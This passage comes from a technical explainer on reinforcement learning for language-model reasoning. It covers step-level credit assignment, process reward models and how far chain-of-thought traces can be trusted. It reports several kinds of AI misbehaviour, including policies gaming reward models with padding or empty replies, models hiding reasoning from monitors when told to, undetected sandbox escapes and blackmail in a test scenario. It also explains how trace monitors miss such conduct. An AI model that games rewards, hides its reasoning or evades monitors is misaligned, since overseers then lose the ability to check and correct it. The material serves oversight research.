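A 200-step trace would need 1,800 continuations, and Yang and colleagues consider this approach too computationally demanding for long reasoning. *TPPO* (2026) goes back to the value network and tries to improve how it learns, which requires no additional rollouts.

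Restarting may not be possible for agents. Zhang points out that feeding a text back to a model does not restore the web pages, files or other surroundings that the agent had changed by that point. It also does not exactly restore the model's state, which adds noise to the comparison.

### Why the changes in value add up

If each step earns the change in the chance of success, the total for a rollout with $T$ steps is

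$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-p_{t-1})=(p_1-p_0)+(p_2-p_1)+\dots+(p_T-p_{T-1})=p_T-p_0$$

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After the last step the answer is known, so $p_T$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The changes for rollout E therefore add up to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and those for F add up to 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

The credits for the steps add up to the outcome reward minus the chance of success at the start. The method divides the outcome reward differently among the steps but adds no extra reward. A useless remark earns nothing. A model that spoils its solution and then repairs it loses some credit and regains the same amount, so it can't raise its total by repeatedly making and fixing mistakes.

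This protection depends on checking the final answer. If a learned grader supplies $p_T$ as well, the policy can raise the total by ending with something the grader overrates. The sum also counts each step once, whereas training applies a step's advantage to every token in it, so a long step moves the parameters more than a short one with the same advantage.

### Sparing what came before the first error

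A developer whose grader can find the first mistake doesn't need to restart from every step. Liu and colleagues use a PRM only to find that mistake. Every token in a correct rollout gets a value of 1. In a failed rollout, the tokens before the first error get $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses, and the rest get 0. The algorithm averages the values within each rollout, averages those results across the group, and subtracts the group average from every token's value.

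With $\alpha=0.5$ and steps of equal length, rollout E averages 1 and rollout F averages one-third, so the group mean is two-thirds. Every token in E gets about +0.33. In F, the wrong division gets −0.67, but the two correct lines still get −0.17. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues found it better to raise any negative advantage on a correct opening to zero, which would remove the penalty on those two lines.

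Unlike GRPO, the method also learns from groups in which every rollout fails. If both attempts had failed as F did, the group mean would be one-third, so the correct lines would get +0.17 and the wrong one −0.33. Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised tree of reasoning steps where correct paths are rare, the number of samples needed with outcome rewards grows at least like $2^H/H$, where $H$ is the depth of the tree. With their reward, the number grows at most like $H$, apart from logarithmic factors.

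They compared the method with outcome-only training and with two earlier ways of using a PRM. One mixed the average step score into the reward, and the other gave a failed rollout partial credit based on how much of it came before the first error. Both reduced the step scores to a single number for the whole rollout. The new method did better than all three across several maths benchmarks, both on the first attempt and when one correct answer in several attempts was enough.

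On very hard problems, an opening can be correct without bringing the model any closer to the answer. Yang and colleagues tested 334 problems on which their model had failed 128 times in a row. Fresh attempts succeeded about 0.10% of the time, and continuations of a correct opening about 0.07%. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that correct openings help. On 8 of 30 competition problems, all 32 of the model's attempts failed, but at least one correct opening led to the right answer when the model continued it 32 times. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because continuing 32 openings 32 times each gives the model 1,024 more attempts.

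*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses the step judgments as a filter. A correct step keeps the rollout's advantage if it is positive, and a wrong step keeps it if it is negative. Otherwise, the step's advantage is set to zero. In rollout F, this would penalize only the wrong division. The detour in E would keep its full reward because nothing in it is false.

On three maths tests, this filter averaged 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when every token got the advantage from the grader's overall verdict. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so the difference amounts to fewer than three of those problems. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy learned to write so many steps that the grader missed most of the mistakes, which left little for the filter to remove.

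The same idea works for rubrics. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) links each rubric item to the step it concerns and normalises the rewards step by step. In *DRACO* (2026), a judge cites the steps behind each of its ratings, and the algorithm shifts the rollout's advantage towards those steps without changing the total. Each step's advantage keeps the same sign as the rollout's, so a good step in a poor rollout can get a smaller penalty but never a reward.

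### Replacing the faulty step

A negative advantage makes a wrong step less likely, but it doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Yang and colleagues' intervention training (InT) has the model propose a replacement.

1. The model reads its own failed attempt alongside a reference solution and looks for the first wrong step.
2. It writes one new step to replace it. The researchers discard any replacement that gives away the final answer.
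3. They fine-tune the model on the correct opening followed by the new step.
4. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows.

For rollout F, the model would keep the first two lines and replace the third with "26 ÷ 2 = 13", which would give away the answer in a problem this short. The method works because comparing an attempt with a known solution is easier than solving the problem.

The researchers tested the replacements on the same 334 hard problems, using a model with 4 billion parameters.

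| What the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The opening and the original wrong step | 0.07% | 29 |
| The opening and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| The opening and a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

The replacement raised the success rate about 22-fold, though most continuations still failed. Most of the improvement depended on the reference solution, so a developer can't expect the same results on problems without one. Together, the replacements and the final stage of reinforcement learning raised accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, to nearly 14 percentage points above the original model's.

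### Branching where the predicted answer changes

A developer who can run only a few restarts per rollout has to choose where to place them. Restarting after the outcome is settled gives the algorithm almost no information, because all the continuations end the same way. Earlier methods restarted at fixed intervals, or where the model was least certain of its next word. But a model may be uncertain which of two phrasings to use when the answer is already settled, or be confident of its next word while making a decisive mistake.

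*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) instead looks for the step that most changes the answer the model would give. At up to 16 line breaks in a finished rollout, a program adds the words "So the final answer is" and reads the model's probabilities for the next token. It compares the distributions $b$ and $b'$ at neighbouring line breaks using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(b,b')=\frac12\sum_v b(v)\log\frac{b(v)}{m(v)}+\frac12\sum_v b'(v)\log\frac{b'(v)}{m(v)},\qquad m=\frac{b+b'}{2}$$

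The score is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and it can't exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$. If a step raises the probability of 13 from 20% to 80%, and 12 is the only alternative, the score is about 0.19.

The algorithm then branches just before the step with the highest score. For each question, the policy writes four rollouts, then two more endings for each rollout, making twelve in all. An ending's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the average for all twelve and with the average for the endings that share its branch point.

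The experiments compared this rule with branching at the midpoint and with branching where the wording was most uncertain, using the same number of rollouts for each. On OLMo-3-7B, the rule beat the stronger alternative by 2.6 percentage points across the maths tests and by 6.5 points on medium-difficulty programming problems. Asking for the predicted answers added about 1% overhead to each training step in maths and less than 5% in programming.

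An unreliable prediction does little harm here because it only determines where to branch. Credit still comes from checking the final answers, so a poor prediction wastes a branch but can't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

### Why adding up step scores goes wrong

Standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards. If a PRM's step scores serve as rewards, ten steps at 0.9 earn 9, while five earn only 4.5. The policy can double its reward by writing twice as much. Other ways of combining the scores change this incentive:

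| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| Nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

If the scores for each step are added up, a padded solution with a serious mistake can score higher than a short solution with none. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested summed scores in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially solved 24.9% of MATH problems. Training it with rewards for right answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When they added the summed scores of a process reward model (PRM) to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

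The policy had learned to fill its solutions with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the PRM scored at 0.98 and 0.97. One solution earned a total of 146. Some later steps were a single word or an emoji. A right answer earned 5 in these experiments, so six empty steps scored at 0.9 each earned more than solving the problem.

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so a good step earns nothing and a bad one loses reward. The second, *Delta*, subtracts the next step's score from the current one, whereas a progress reward subtracts the previous value. Delta works because the training algorithm credits each step with its own reward and all the later ones. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with only the final answer to follow, Delta gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Adding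 up the rewards from each step onwards gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 again, so each step is credited with its original score and padding can't increase it.

With both repairs, accuracy was 31.4%, less than a point higher than with training on right answers alone. The repairs stopped the damage, but the PRM contributed little. Normalising the step scores as DeepSeek had done only delayed the problem. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

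Dividing by the number of steps doesn't fully solve the problem either, because padding still raises the average of a flawed solution. Rahman and colleagues saw a policy exploit this when the share of correct steps made up 40% of its reward. The policy split simple operations into many tiny steps. This reward performed worst of the four they tried. Another of their rewards gave each correct step $1/n$ in a solution with $n$ steps. Without a further penalty, the policy put its whole solution into one step to earn the full 1.

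A negative score can also distort the length of a trace. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, describe a "cumulative trap", in which adding up step scores lengthens traces or cuts exploration short, depending on the scores' sign. They divide the total by the trace's length. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies a score for useful steps by separate factors for low-value steps and for length, so a short solution with no useful steps still scores zero.

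### What the minimum costs

Taking the lowest step score removes the reward for padding, since another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method on this rule. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution with $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

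In practice, they use a smooth version that multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

Lower scores get larger weights. With the paper's setting of $T=0.1$ and scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the last step gets more than 99.9% of the weight. The ordinary training code can then add up the weighted scores, and the result is close to the lowest original score.

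They compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five maths benchmarks before training. With sums, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had dropped to about 30% by step 80. With the minimum, the average reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from checking answers alone. Also checking the answers to a tenth of the problems raised it to 53.3%.

Almost all of that last gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Without AMC23, the three trained models average between 45.3% and 46.0%. Combining the two rewards also gave the best average on two other models, though by smaller margins of 2.0 and 2.7 points. The evidence that the minimum prevents an early collapse is much stronger than the evidence for any particular gain in accuracy.

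Taking the minimum discards most of the PRM's step scores. A solution with one bad step can get the same score as a solution with five, and improving any step except the worst does not raise the score. Steps after the worst one get no credit even if they are sound. Steps before it share its low score, so the correct opening of a failed rollout is again penalised for a later mistake, even though the PRM's other scores could have prevented this.

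It also doesn't stop reward hacking for good. When Cheng and colleagues relied on the PRM alone, the policy began to exploit it at about training step 270, writing replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each reasoning step without access to later ones, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited the same rule with its introductory remarks. Checking at least some of the answers therefore helps.

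### What credit for text leaves out

All these methods estimate which *text* helped the policy reach the reward. Zhang warns that their estimates can measure different things, because a step's effect depends on what it is compared with and which policy finishes the solution. A score from a PRM or a judge is only a prediction of that effect until someone checks it against restarts.

Even a perfect estimate would not identify the computation that produced the text. Restarts after "96 − 70 = 26" measure how often the policy succeeds once that line has been written, regardless of how the network produced it. One version of the branching method reads the network's inner layers, but only to choose where to branch.

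## Why a rewarded trace does not identify the reasoning behind it

Even if a developer knew which lines of a trace had earned the reward, the network could have produced those lines in several ways. The update makes the lines more likely by changing the network that produced them. A factor that doesn't appear in the trace may have determined the answer, the network may have done part of the work before generating any text, or it may have been following an aim quite different from the one a reader would infer.

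### What a trace can leave out

Researchers look for omissions by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B, and checking whether the trace mentions the hint. Suppose the model chooses B in 20 of 100 attempts without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. Leaving chance variation aside, the hint caused at least 40 of those 60 answers. If only 30 of the 60 traces mention the hint, then at least 10 answers depended on it even though their traces don't mention it, but the test can't identify which ones.

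Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how strongly such hints work. They gave multiple-choice questions to three families of open models and attributed the hint to a professor, a friend or a dog. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer without the hint and $p'$ the probability with it, then on average

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}\approx\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\delta$$

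with a roughly constant shift $\delta$. A shift of 1.5, for example, would raise a 20% chance to 53% and a 2% chance to 8%. The shift persisted even when the prompt described the source as inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it.

A trace can openly mention a hint's influence, as when one small model wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition". But a hint changes the probabilities of answers, and the model might have chosen the same answer without it. A trace can therefore overstate an influence as well as omit one. Guo and colleagues measured how much hints changed the answers but did not count how many traces mentioned them.

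Other tests give the trace to a second model, the monitor, which has to predict something about the output without seeing the final answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six such tests. In some, the monitor has to spot the effect of a planted hint, or of an instruction that gives the model a reason to answer wrongly. In others, it has to name the theorems the model applied, or predict whether the model will claim to have finished a task that lacked essential information. These tests measure monitorability, and a monitor can pass them with a very incomplete trace as long as the trace contains the clue it needs.

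Models have also become better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models mostly failed to follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning, and that they did worse the longer they reasoned. The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions 16.1% of the time and its later GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, at matched reasoning lengths. When the prompt told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the trace caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for the earlier model.

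Those results come from models following explicit instructions. They show that models can hide something, but are weak evidence that models do so habitually. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the link between control of the trace and monitorability depended on which tests it compared. Training can also teach models to hide things without any instruction, if the reward penalises what the trace reveals.

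### What happens after someone edits a trace

A hint test changes the question, but researchers can also change the trace and check whether the answer changes too. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) collected correct traces from nine open-weight reasoning models. They cut each trace at one of five points, made one of seven edits and had the model that wrote the trace continue from there. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer.

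The table lists the edits and their average effect on trace length for the smallest model and one of the strongest.

| Edit | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Another model writes one correct step | +14% | +8% |
| Another model rewords the trace so far | −37% | −44% |
| A Wikipedia paragraph replaces a step | +665% | +167% |
| Random characters fill a third of a step | +111% | +6% |
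| A wrong step | +32% | +16% |
| An invented mathematical fact | +66% | +18% |
| The start of a trace on another subject | +146% | +35% |

The models nearly always recovered, although the smallest recovered less often and early edits did more damage than late ones. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between those steps.

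This has two possible explanations. The network may have had the right answer, or been able to reach it, without the text, so a bad line made little difference. Or it may have processed the bad line, detected the conflict and written a correction, in which case the text mattered a great deal. The traces give some support to the second explanation, because sentences expressing doubt ("Wait, no, that's not quite right") became more common straight after an edit and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences.

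Changing step 4 of the bakery problem to "96 − 70 = 36" and making the model answer at once could separate the two. If the model gives 18, it used the written number. If it gives 13, it got the number from somewhere else, perhaps by redoing the subtraction internally. Von Recum and colleagues let the models go on writing, so their results cannot distinguish these cases. They also used only problems that all the models had already solved, which makes recovery easier. Robustness to an edit shows that a model can get back to the right answer, but not what produced the answer in the original trace.

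Rewording caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it kept the meaning. Sentences expressing doubt normally made up about 15% of a trace, but only about 7% of the reworded text, and the models kept the more confident style when they continued. Most models' reasoning also became shorter. A grader could not mark a phrase such as "let me check" as correct and might well treat it as padding, but the phrase can affect what the model does next.

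The researchers added the word "Wait" after each edit on a set of logic problems. This raised the models' recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the edit had inserted unrelated reasoning near the start, but by less than one point after a wrong step.

They also had one model finish another's trace after the first 30%. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of the problems when it took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, close to its 99.3% with its own traces. The small model recovered on 67.1% with QwQ's traces and 65.3% with its own, so it evidently gained very little of QwQ's ability from the opening text. Rewarding identical text would likewise have different effects on the two networks.

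### Work the network does without writing

A model runs many layers of calculation for each token, so it can do a good deal of work before it writes the first word of a trace. Researchers measure this by forbidding the model to reason in writing and finding the hardest problems it can still solve. They express the result as a *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning at about three minutes, across 43 benchmarks. It found that this horizon for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

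Most people could solve the bakery problem in less than three minutes, so a model of this kind may not need the five lines it writes. If it works out the answer, 13, before it starts writing, a high score for the lines mainly rewards skill at setting out a solution, which may be separate from skill at finding one.

Models can solve a growing range of problems without writing any working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested before got beyond problems of about six minutes. The increase is nearly three doublings, although the test covers only maths and the times are estimates of difficulty. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that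 make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and the full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

Part of the cause lies in pretraining, the initial training on existing text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower *perplexity* after this stage are better at unwritten reasoning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

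$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)$$

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Pretraining lowers perplexity, so a model's ability to reason without writing can grow even if no reward ever favours it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence of the correlation between perplexity and this ability, and argues that all leading developers should publish the correlation for their own models.

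Some changes to a network's design have a similar effect. A *looped* model passes the text through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Astra is such a model, according to press reports that draganover cites. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the Ouro models at different loop depths on eight tasks. On most tasks the traces stayed about the same length, and changes in length did not explain the changes in monitorability. A developer therefore can't reliably tell from a trace's length how much of the reasoning it contains.

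Reinforcement learning seems to have more effect on what a model can keep out of its trace. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its trace. In March, the company had found that more post-training reduced this control. The findings may differ because the kinds of training differed, and neither control nor what a model can do without writing out its reasoning is a perfect proxy for monitorability. But direct tests on Astra are consistent with the November finding. The Stack, a trade publication, quotes OpenAI's documentation as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

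### Different motives, same reward

Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned the reward, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to run right. In every training level, running right and going for the coin had earned the same reward, so nobody could have told from the training record which of them the agent had learned.

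The behavioural selection model from the first section generalises this. Any computation, or cognitive pattern, that contributes to rewarded behaviour can gain influence, whether or not the designer had it in mind. In a simple version, pattern $i$ controls a share $w_i$ of the attempts and earns an average reward $r_i$, and each round of training sets its new share in proportion to the reward it brought in:

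$$w_i'=\frac{w_i r_i}{\sum_j w_j r_j}$$

Suppose "run right" starts with 70% of the attempts and "go to the coin" with 30%. If both always reach the coin, the shares stay at 70% and 30% however long training lasts. If the coin is elsewhere in one level out of ten, and "run right" gets no reward there, its average reward is 0.9. Its share then falls to about 45% after ten rounds and 9% after thirty. Real networks are messier, because patterns overlap and several can contribute to the same rollout.

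When two patterns earn the same reward, the result depends on which was stronger beforehand and which is easier for training to build. Puria (2026) argues in a forum post, *Puria's Shortform*, that training makes highly rewarded behaviour more skilled but also reinforces the motive behind it, at the expense of other motives that could have produced the same behaviour.

For the bakery's letter about stale rolls, the rubric awards 3 points for a true explanation. The policy writes in its trace, "The customer should know what went wrong." A habit of honesty would produce this sentence, and so would a prediction that the grader gives points for explanations. Reasoning directed at some longer-term aim could also produce it, if earning reward during training served that aim. The grader gives the same score in all three cases.

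Distinguishing them requires a situation where they lead to different behaviour, like moving the coin. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test of this kind for language models, and *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it. In the test, researchers take copies of a model that have had different amounts of reinforcement learning and train them on invented documents about what the model's grader likes and what another authority likes, such as its users or the law. They then measure which preferences each copy adopts. If copies with more reinforcement learning follow the grader more, that is evidence that the model has come to seek reward for its own sake.

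The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on automatically checked answers. This counts against the idea that such training always produces reward seekers. But the test covers only the motives that the documents contrast, and a result from one model is weak evidence about models trained differently.

Some developers try to influence the model's motive directly. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that exploiting a faulty test is acceptable, so that it is following instructions when it cheats. Puria warns that the training might still strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to the settings where the prompt appears. A model that cheats to follow instructions could look the same in training as one that cheats to get reward.

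A motive can also spread to models that never received the reward. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, started from a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had been trained to prefer gambles. Its traces sometimes *rationalised* the choice, arguing for a gamble that the model favoured anyway. Koghuashvili then distilled this model into student models, training them to imitate its reasoning and answers.

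Six students started from the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B. They learned from either the ordinary model or the gambling one, on one of three sets of data:

- dilemmas in which either option was allowed
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule

The students of the gambling model also learned to rationalise, as did two students from other model families. Students could learn this even when they trained only on dilemmas where no rule applied and either option was allowed, so searching that data for broken rules would have found nothing.

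### Looking inside the network

If the text leaves the question open, the network itself might settle it. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the network's *activations*, the internal values it computes while processing a text. A simple probe takes a list of activations $h$ and returns

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where training on labelled examples sets $w$ and $b$, and $q$ is the predicted probability of some property, such as "the answer will be odd". A researcher could train one on thousands of problems like the bakery's, using only activations from before the first word of the trace. If the probe predicts the answer well on new problems, the information was already there.

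To test separately whether the network uses that information, the researcher can change the activations along the direction $w$ and check whether the answer changes. A probe also needs labels. Answers are easy to label as odd or even, but nobody has a reliable set of traces labelled "written out of honesty" and "written for the points". If the researcher labels the traces based on their text, the probe may only learn to recognise the wording.

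Developers use probes to flag behaviour that deserves a closer look. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A probe's warning can help a developer decide where to look, but it doesn't show which past reward made the behaviour more likely.

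A second approach runs the same text through the network before and after training and compares the activations:

$$\Delta h(x)=h_{\text{after}}(x)-h_{\text{before}}(x)$$

When comparing activations between versions of a model, both versions must process the same text, because otherwise the difference could come from the words. Olmo 3's published versions let outside researchers make such comparisons. Researchers have used earlier comparisons to distinguish a strengthened circuit from a new route around an old ability. But each comparison covers a whole training run, with thousands of tasks and often several rewards. To tie a change to one reward, a developer would need two runs from the same starting point that differ only in that reward. Even then, someone would have to work out what the changed activations do.

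*Influence estimates* try to link a behaviour to particular training examples. The update rule for reinforcement learning already contains a rough version. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability and $g_b$ for the gradient of the log-probability of some later text $b$ that a developer wants to explain. An update from rollout $i$ changes the log-probability of $b$ by approximately

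$$\alpha A_i\,(g_b\cdot g_i)$$

If the step size $\alpha$ is 0.001, the product of the gradients is 20 and the advantage is +1, the text becomes about 2% more likely, or about 2% less likely if the advantage is −1. A developer could in principle calculate this change for every rollout and list the rollouts that contributed most.

The formula assumes that everything else stays the same, which is rarely true in reinforcement learning. The four bakery rollouts had rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Removing B, the one with two mistakes that cancel, lowers the mean to one third, raises A's advantage from +1 to about +1.41, and changes those of C and D from −1 to about −0.71. It would also have changed the policy that wrote every later batch, and therefore the examples available for training. Recording billions of gradient values for millions of rollouts is another obstacle. Even a good estimate could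 identify an influential rollout without showing which computation in the network it had strengthened.

Finding what caused a trait can be hard even in simpler training, where models learn by imitating a fixed set of examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two unwanted traits of Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, largely to the teacher model that had written the examples. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's responses with another model's removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

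This is probably because many examples teach the same thing, so the rest are enough when a few are removed. An influence method that removes examples one at a time could then give each of them almost no credit. Engels and Nanda write that they still don't know which data points or features transmit such behaviour despite filtering. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own examples, so even this kind of swap would change the examples it generates later.

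### When a trace is still good evidence

Incomplete traces can still be useful to read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring traces misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known way of overseeing AI, but is promising enough to use alongside other methods. They also warn that monitorability may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

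The argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out intermediate steps. A network has a limited number of layers to process each token. When a calculation needs more steps than those layers allow, the network has to write intermediate results in the text and read them back. The trace then serves as working memory, so a plan or aim that affects the result is more likely to appear in it.

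A developer can check whether writing a trace matters on a given task by comparing the model's success rate with and without one. If the model succeeds 90% of the time with a trace and 5% without, writing matters on most attempts. It is less certain that the words carry the reasoning, because every extra token also gives the network more time to compute. Stronger evidence would be that changing a written intermediate result changes the answer accordingly.

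The length of a task is a poor substitute for this test, because a long task may produce a long trace that the model doesn't need. Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trained models on a new collection of over 23 million logic statements. Traces helped when the problems were varied and took only a few steps each. Models that answered directly did better, by up to 50 percentage points, when the problems were much alike and needed many steps. The researchers suggest that a long trace dilutes the information needed for the answer.

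Long traces are useful to a monitor because models have trouble controlling what they contain. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found recent models still struggle to keep specified content out of traces tens of thousands of words long. Monitoring actions alone can be a weak substitute. AISI also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which suggests that hard tasks leave more evidence in actions too.

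Developers may also be able to make traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace $c$ for its *mutual information* with the output $y$, which for a question $x$ is the average of

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x,c)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

If reading the trace raises the predicted probability of the actual output from 0.25 to 0.5, this term is $\log 2\approx0.69$. The method needs no labels or monitor. It was tested on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. On models with undamaged traces, the training also made unsafe responses easier to predict for monitors that read the text and for probes.

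That makes the trace a better guide to what the model will do, but leaves open how the network decided to do it. A trace that began "the answer is 13" would predict the bakery answer almost perfectly, even if the network had guessed that number.

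## Measuring which behaviours the reward strengthens

A developer who can't identify the computation behind a trace can still count what the model does. Some behaviours become more common during training and others die out. Predicting which takes five steps:

1. Name a behaviour precisely enough that two people would usually agree on whether a rollout contains it.
2. Label it in several rollouts of each task.
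3. Compare the rewards of rollouts with and without it, within each task.
4. Use its frequency and its reward advantage to predict how fast it will grow or shrink.
5. Measure its frequency again at later *checkpoints*, the copies of the model that the developer saves during training.

### Finding and labelling a behaviour

Labellers can easily recognise a specific behaviour in a solution to the bakery problem, such as "multiplies the answer back to check it", but a description like "reasons carefully" leaves too much to their judgement. Developers who don't know which behaviours to look for can use software to suggest some. Rosu and Wang did this with 81,000 transcripts from the auditing models they had trained. A small language model summarised the strategy in each transcript, and a program grouped similar summaries. The researchers identified 14 strategies this way and tracked each one's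 share of the transcripts through training.

A language model usually does the labelling, and its mistakes matter most for rare behaviours. If a behaviour has frequency $p$, and the labeller catches a share $s$ of the true cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other rollouts, the measured frequency is

$$sp+f(1-p)$$

With $p=0.02$, $s=0.9$ and $f=0.02$, the measured frequency is 3.8%, and more than half of the flagged rollouts are false alarms.

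Labels can also go out of date as the policy's wording changes. When OpenAI searched the reasoning of its o3 model for references to graders and oversight, it found that the model had increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to them during training. Finding these words took extensive reading by hand. A keyword list written at the start of training would have missed them, and might have made a growing habit appear to be shrinking.

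### Comparing rewards within each task

Suppose the behaviour is checking the answer, and the policy attempts two problems ten times each.

| Problem | Right answers with a check | Right answers without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 |
| Hard | 3 of 8 | 0 of 2 |
| Both together | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On each problem, the rollouts with a check did better than those without one. Pooling the problems reverses the result because the model checked more often on the hard problem. The comparison within each problem is the relevant one, since GRPO compares rollouts only with others on the same problem.

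Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group puts all tasks on the same scale. On the easy problem, the difference of 0.25 divided by the standard deviation of 0.4 gives 0.63. On the hard one, 0.375 divided by 0.46 gives 0.82. The average of these scaled differences over many tasks is the behaviour's reward advantage, $g$.

Reflection measured $g$ for Beam from a few dozen groups of rollouts before reinforcement learning began. That many may be enough for a common behaviour. But if a behaviour appears in 2% of rollouts, 48 groups of eight would contain only about eight examples. The standard error of $g$ would be nearly 0.4, so a modest advantage would be hard to distinguish from zero.

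### From reward advantage to speed of growth

Reflection found that Beam's behaviour before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its behaviour afterwards, but that the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically during training. To predict these changes, it used an idea from population genetics, where a variant's spread depends on how common it is and how much of an advantage it has.

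The calculation uses the *log-odds* of the behaviour, $L=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when the behaviour appears in half the rollouts. Write $c$ for a learning constant that depends on the training recipe. The log-odds then change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\,c\,g\,p(1-p)$$

This is a version of the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection. It follows from how GRPO sets advantages. Let $A_1$ be the average advantage of rollouts with the behaviour and $A_0$ that of the rest. The advantages in a group average zero, so

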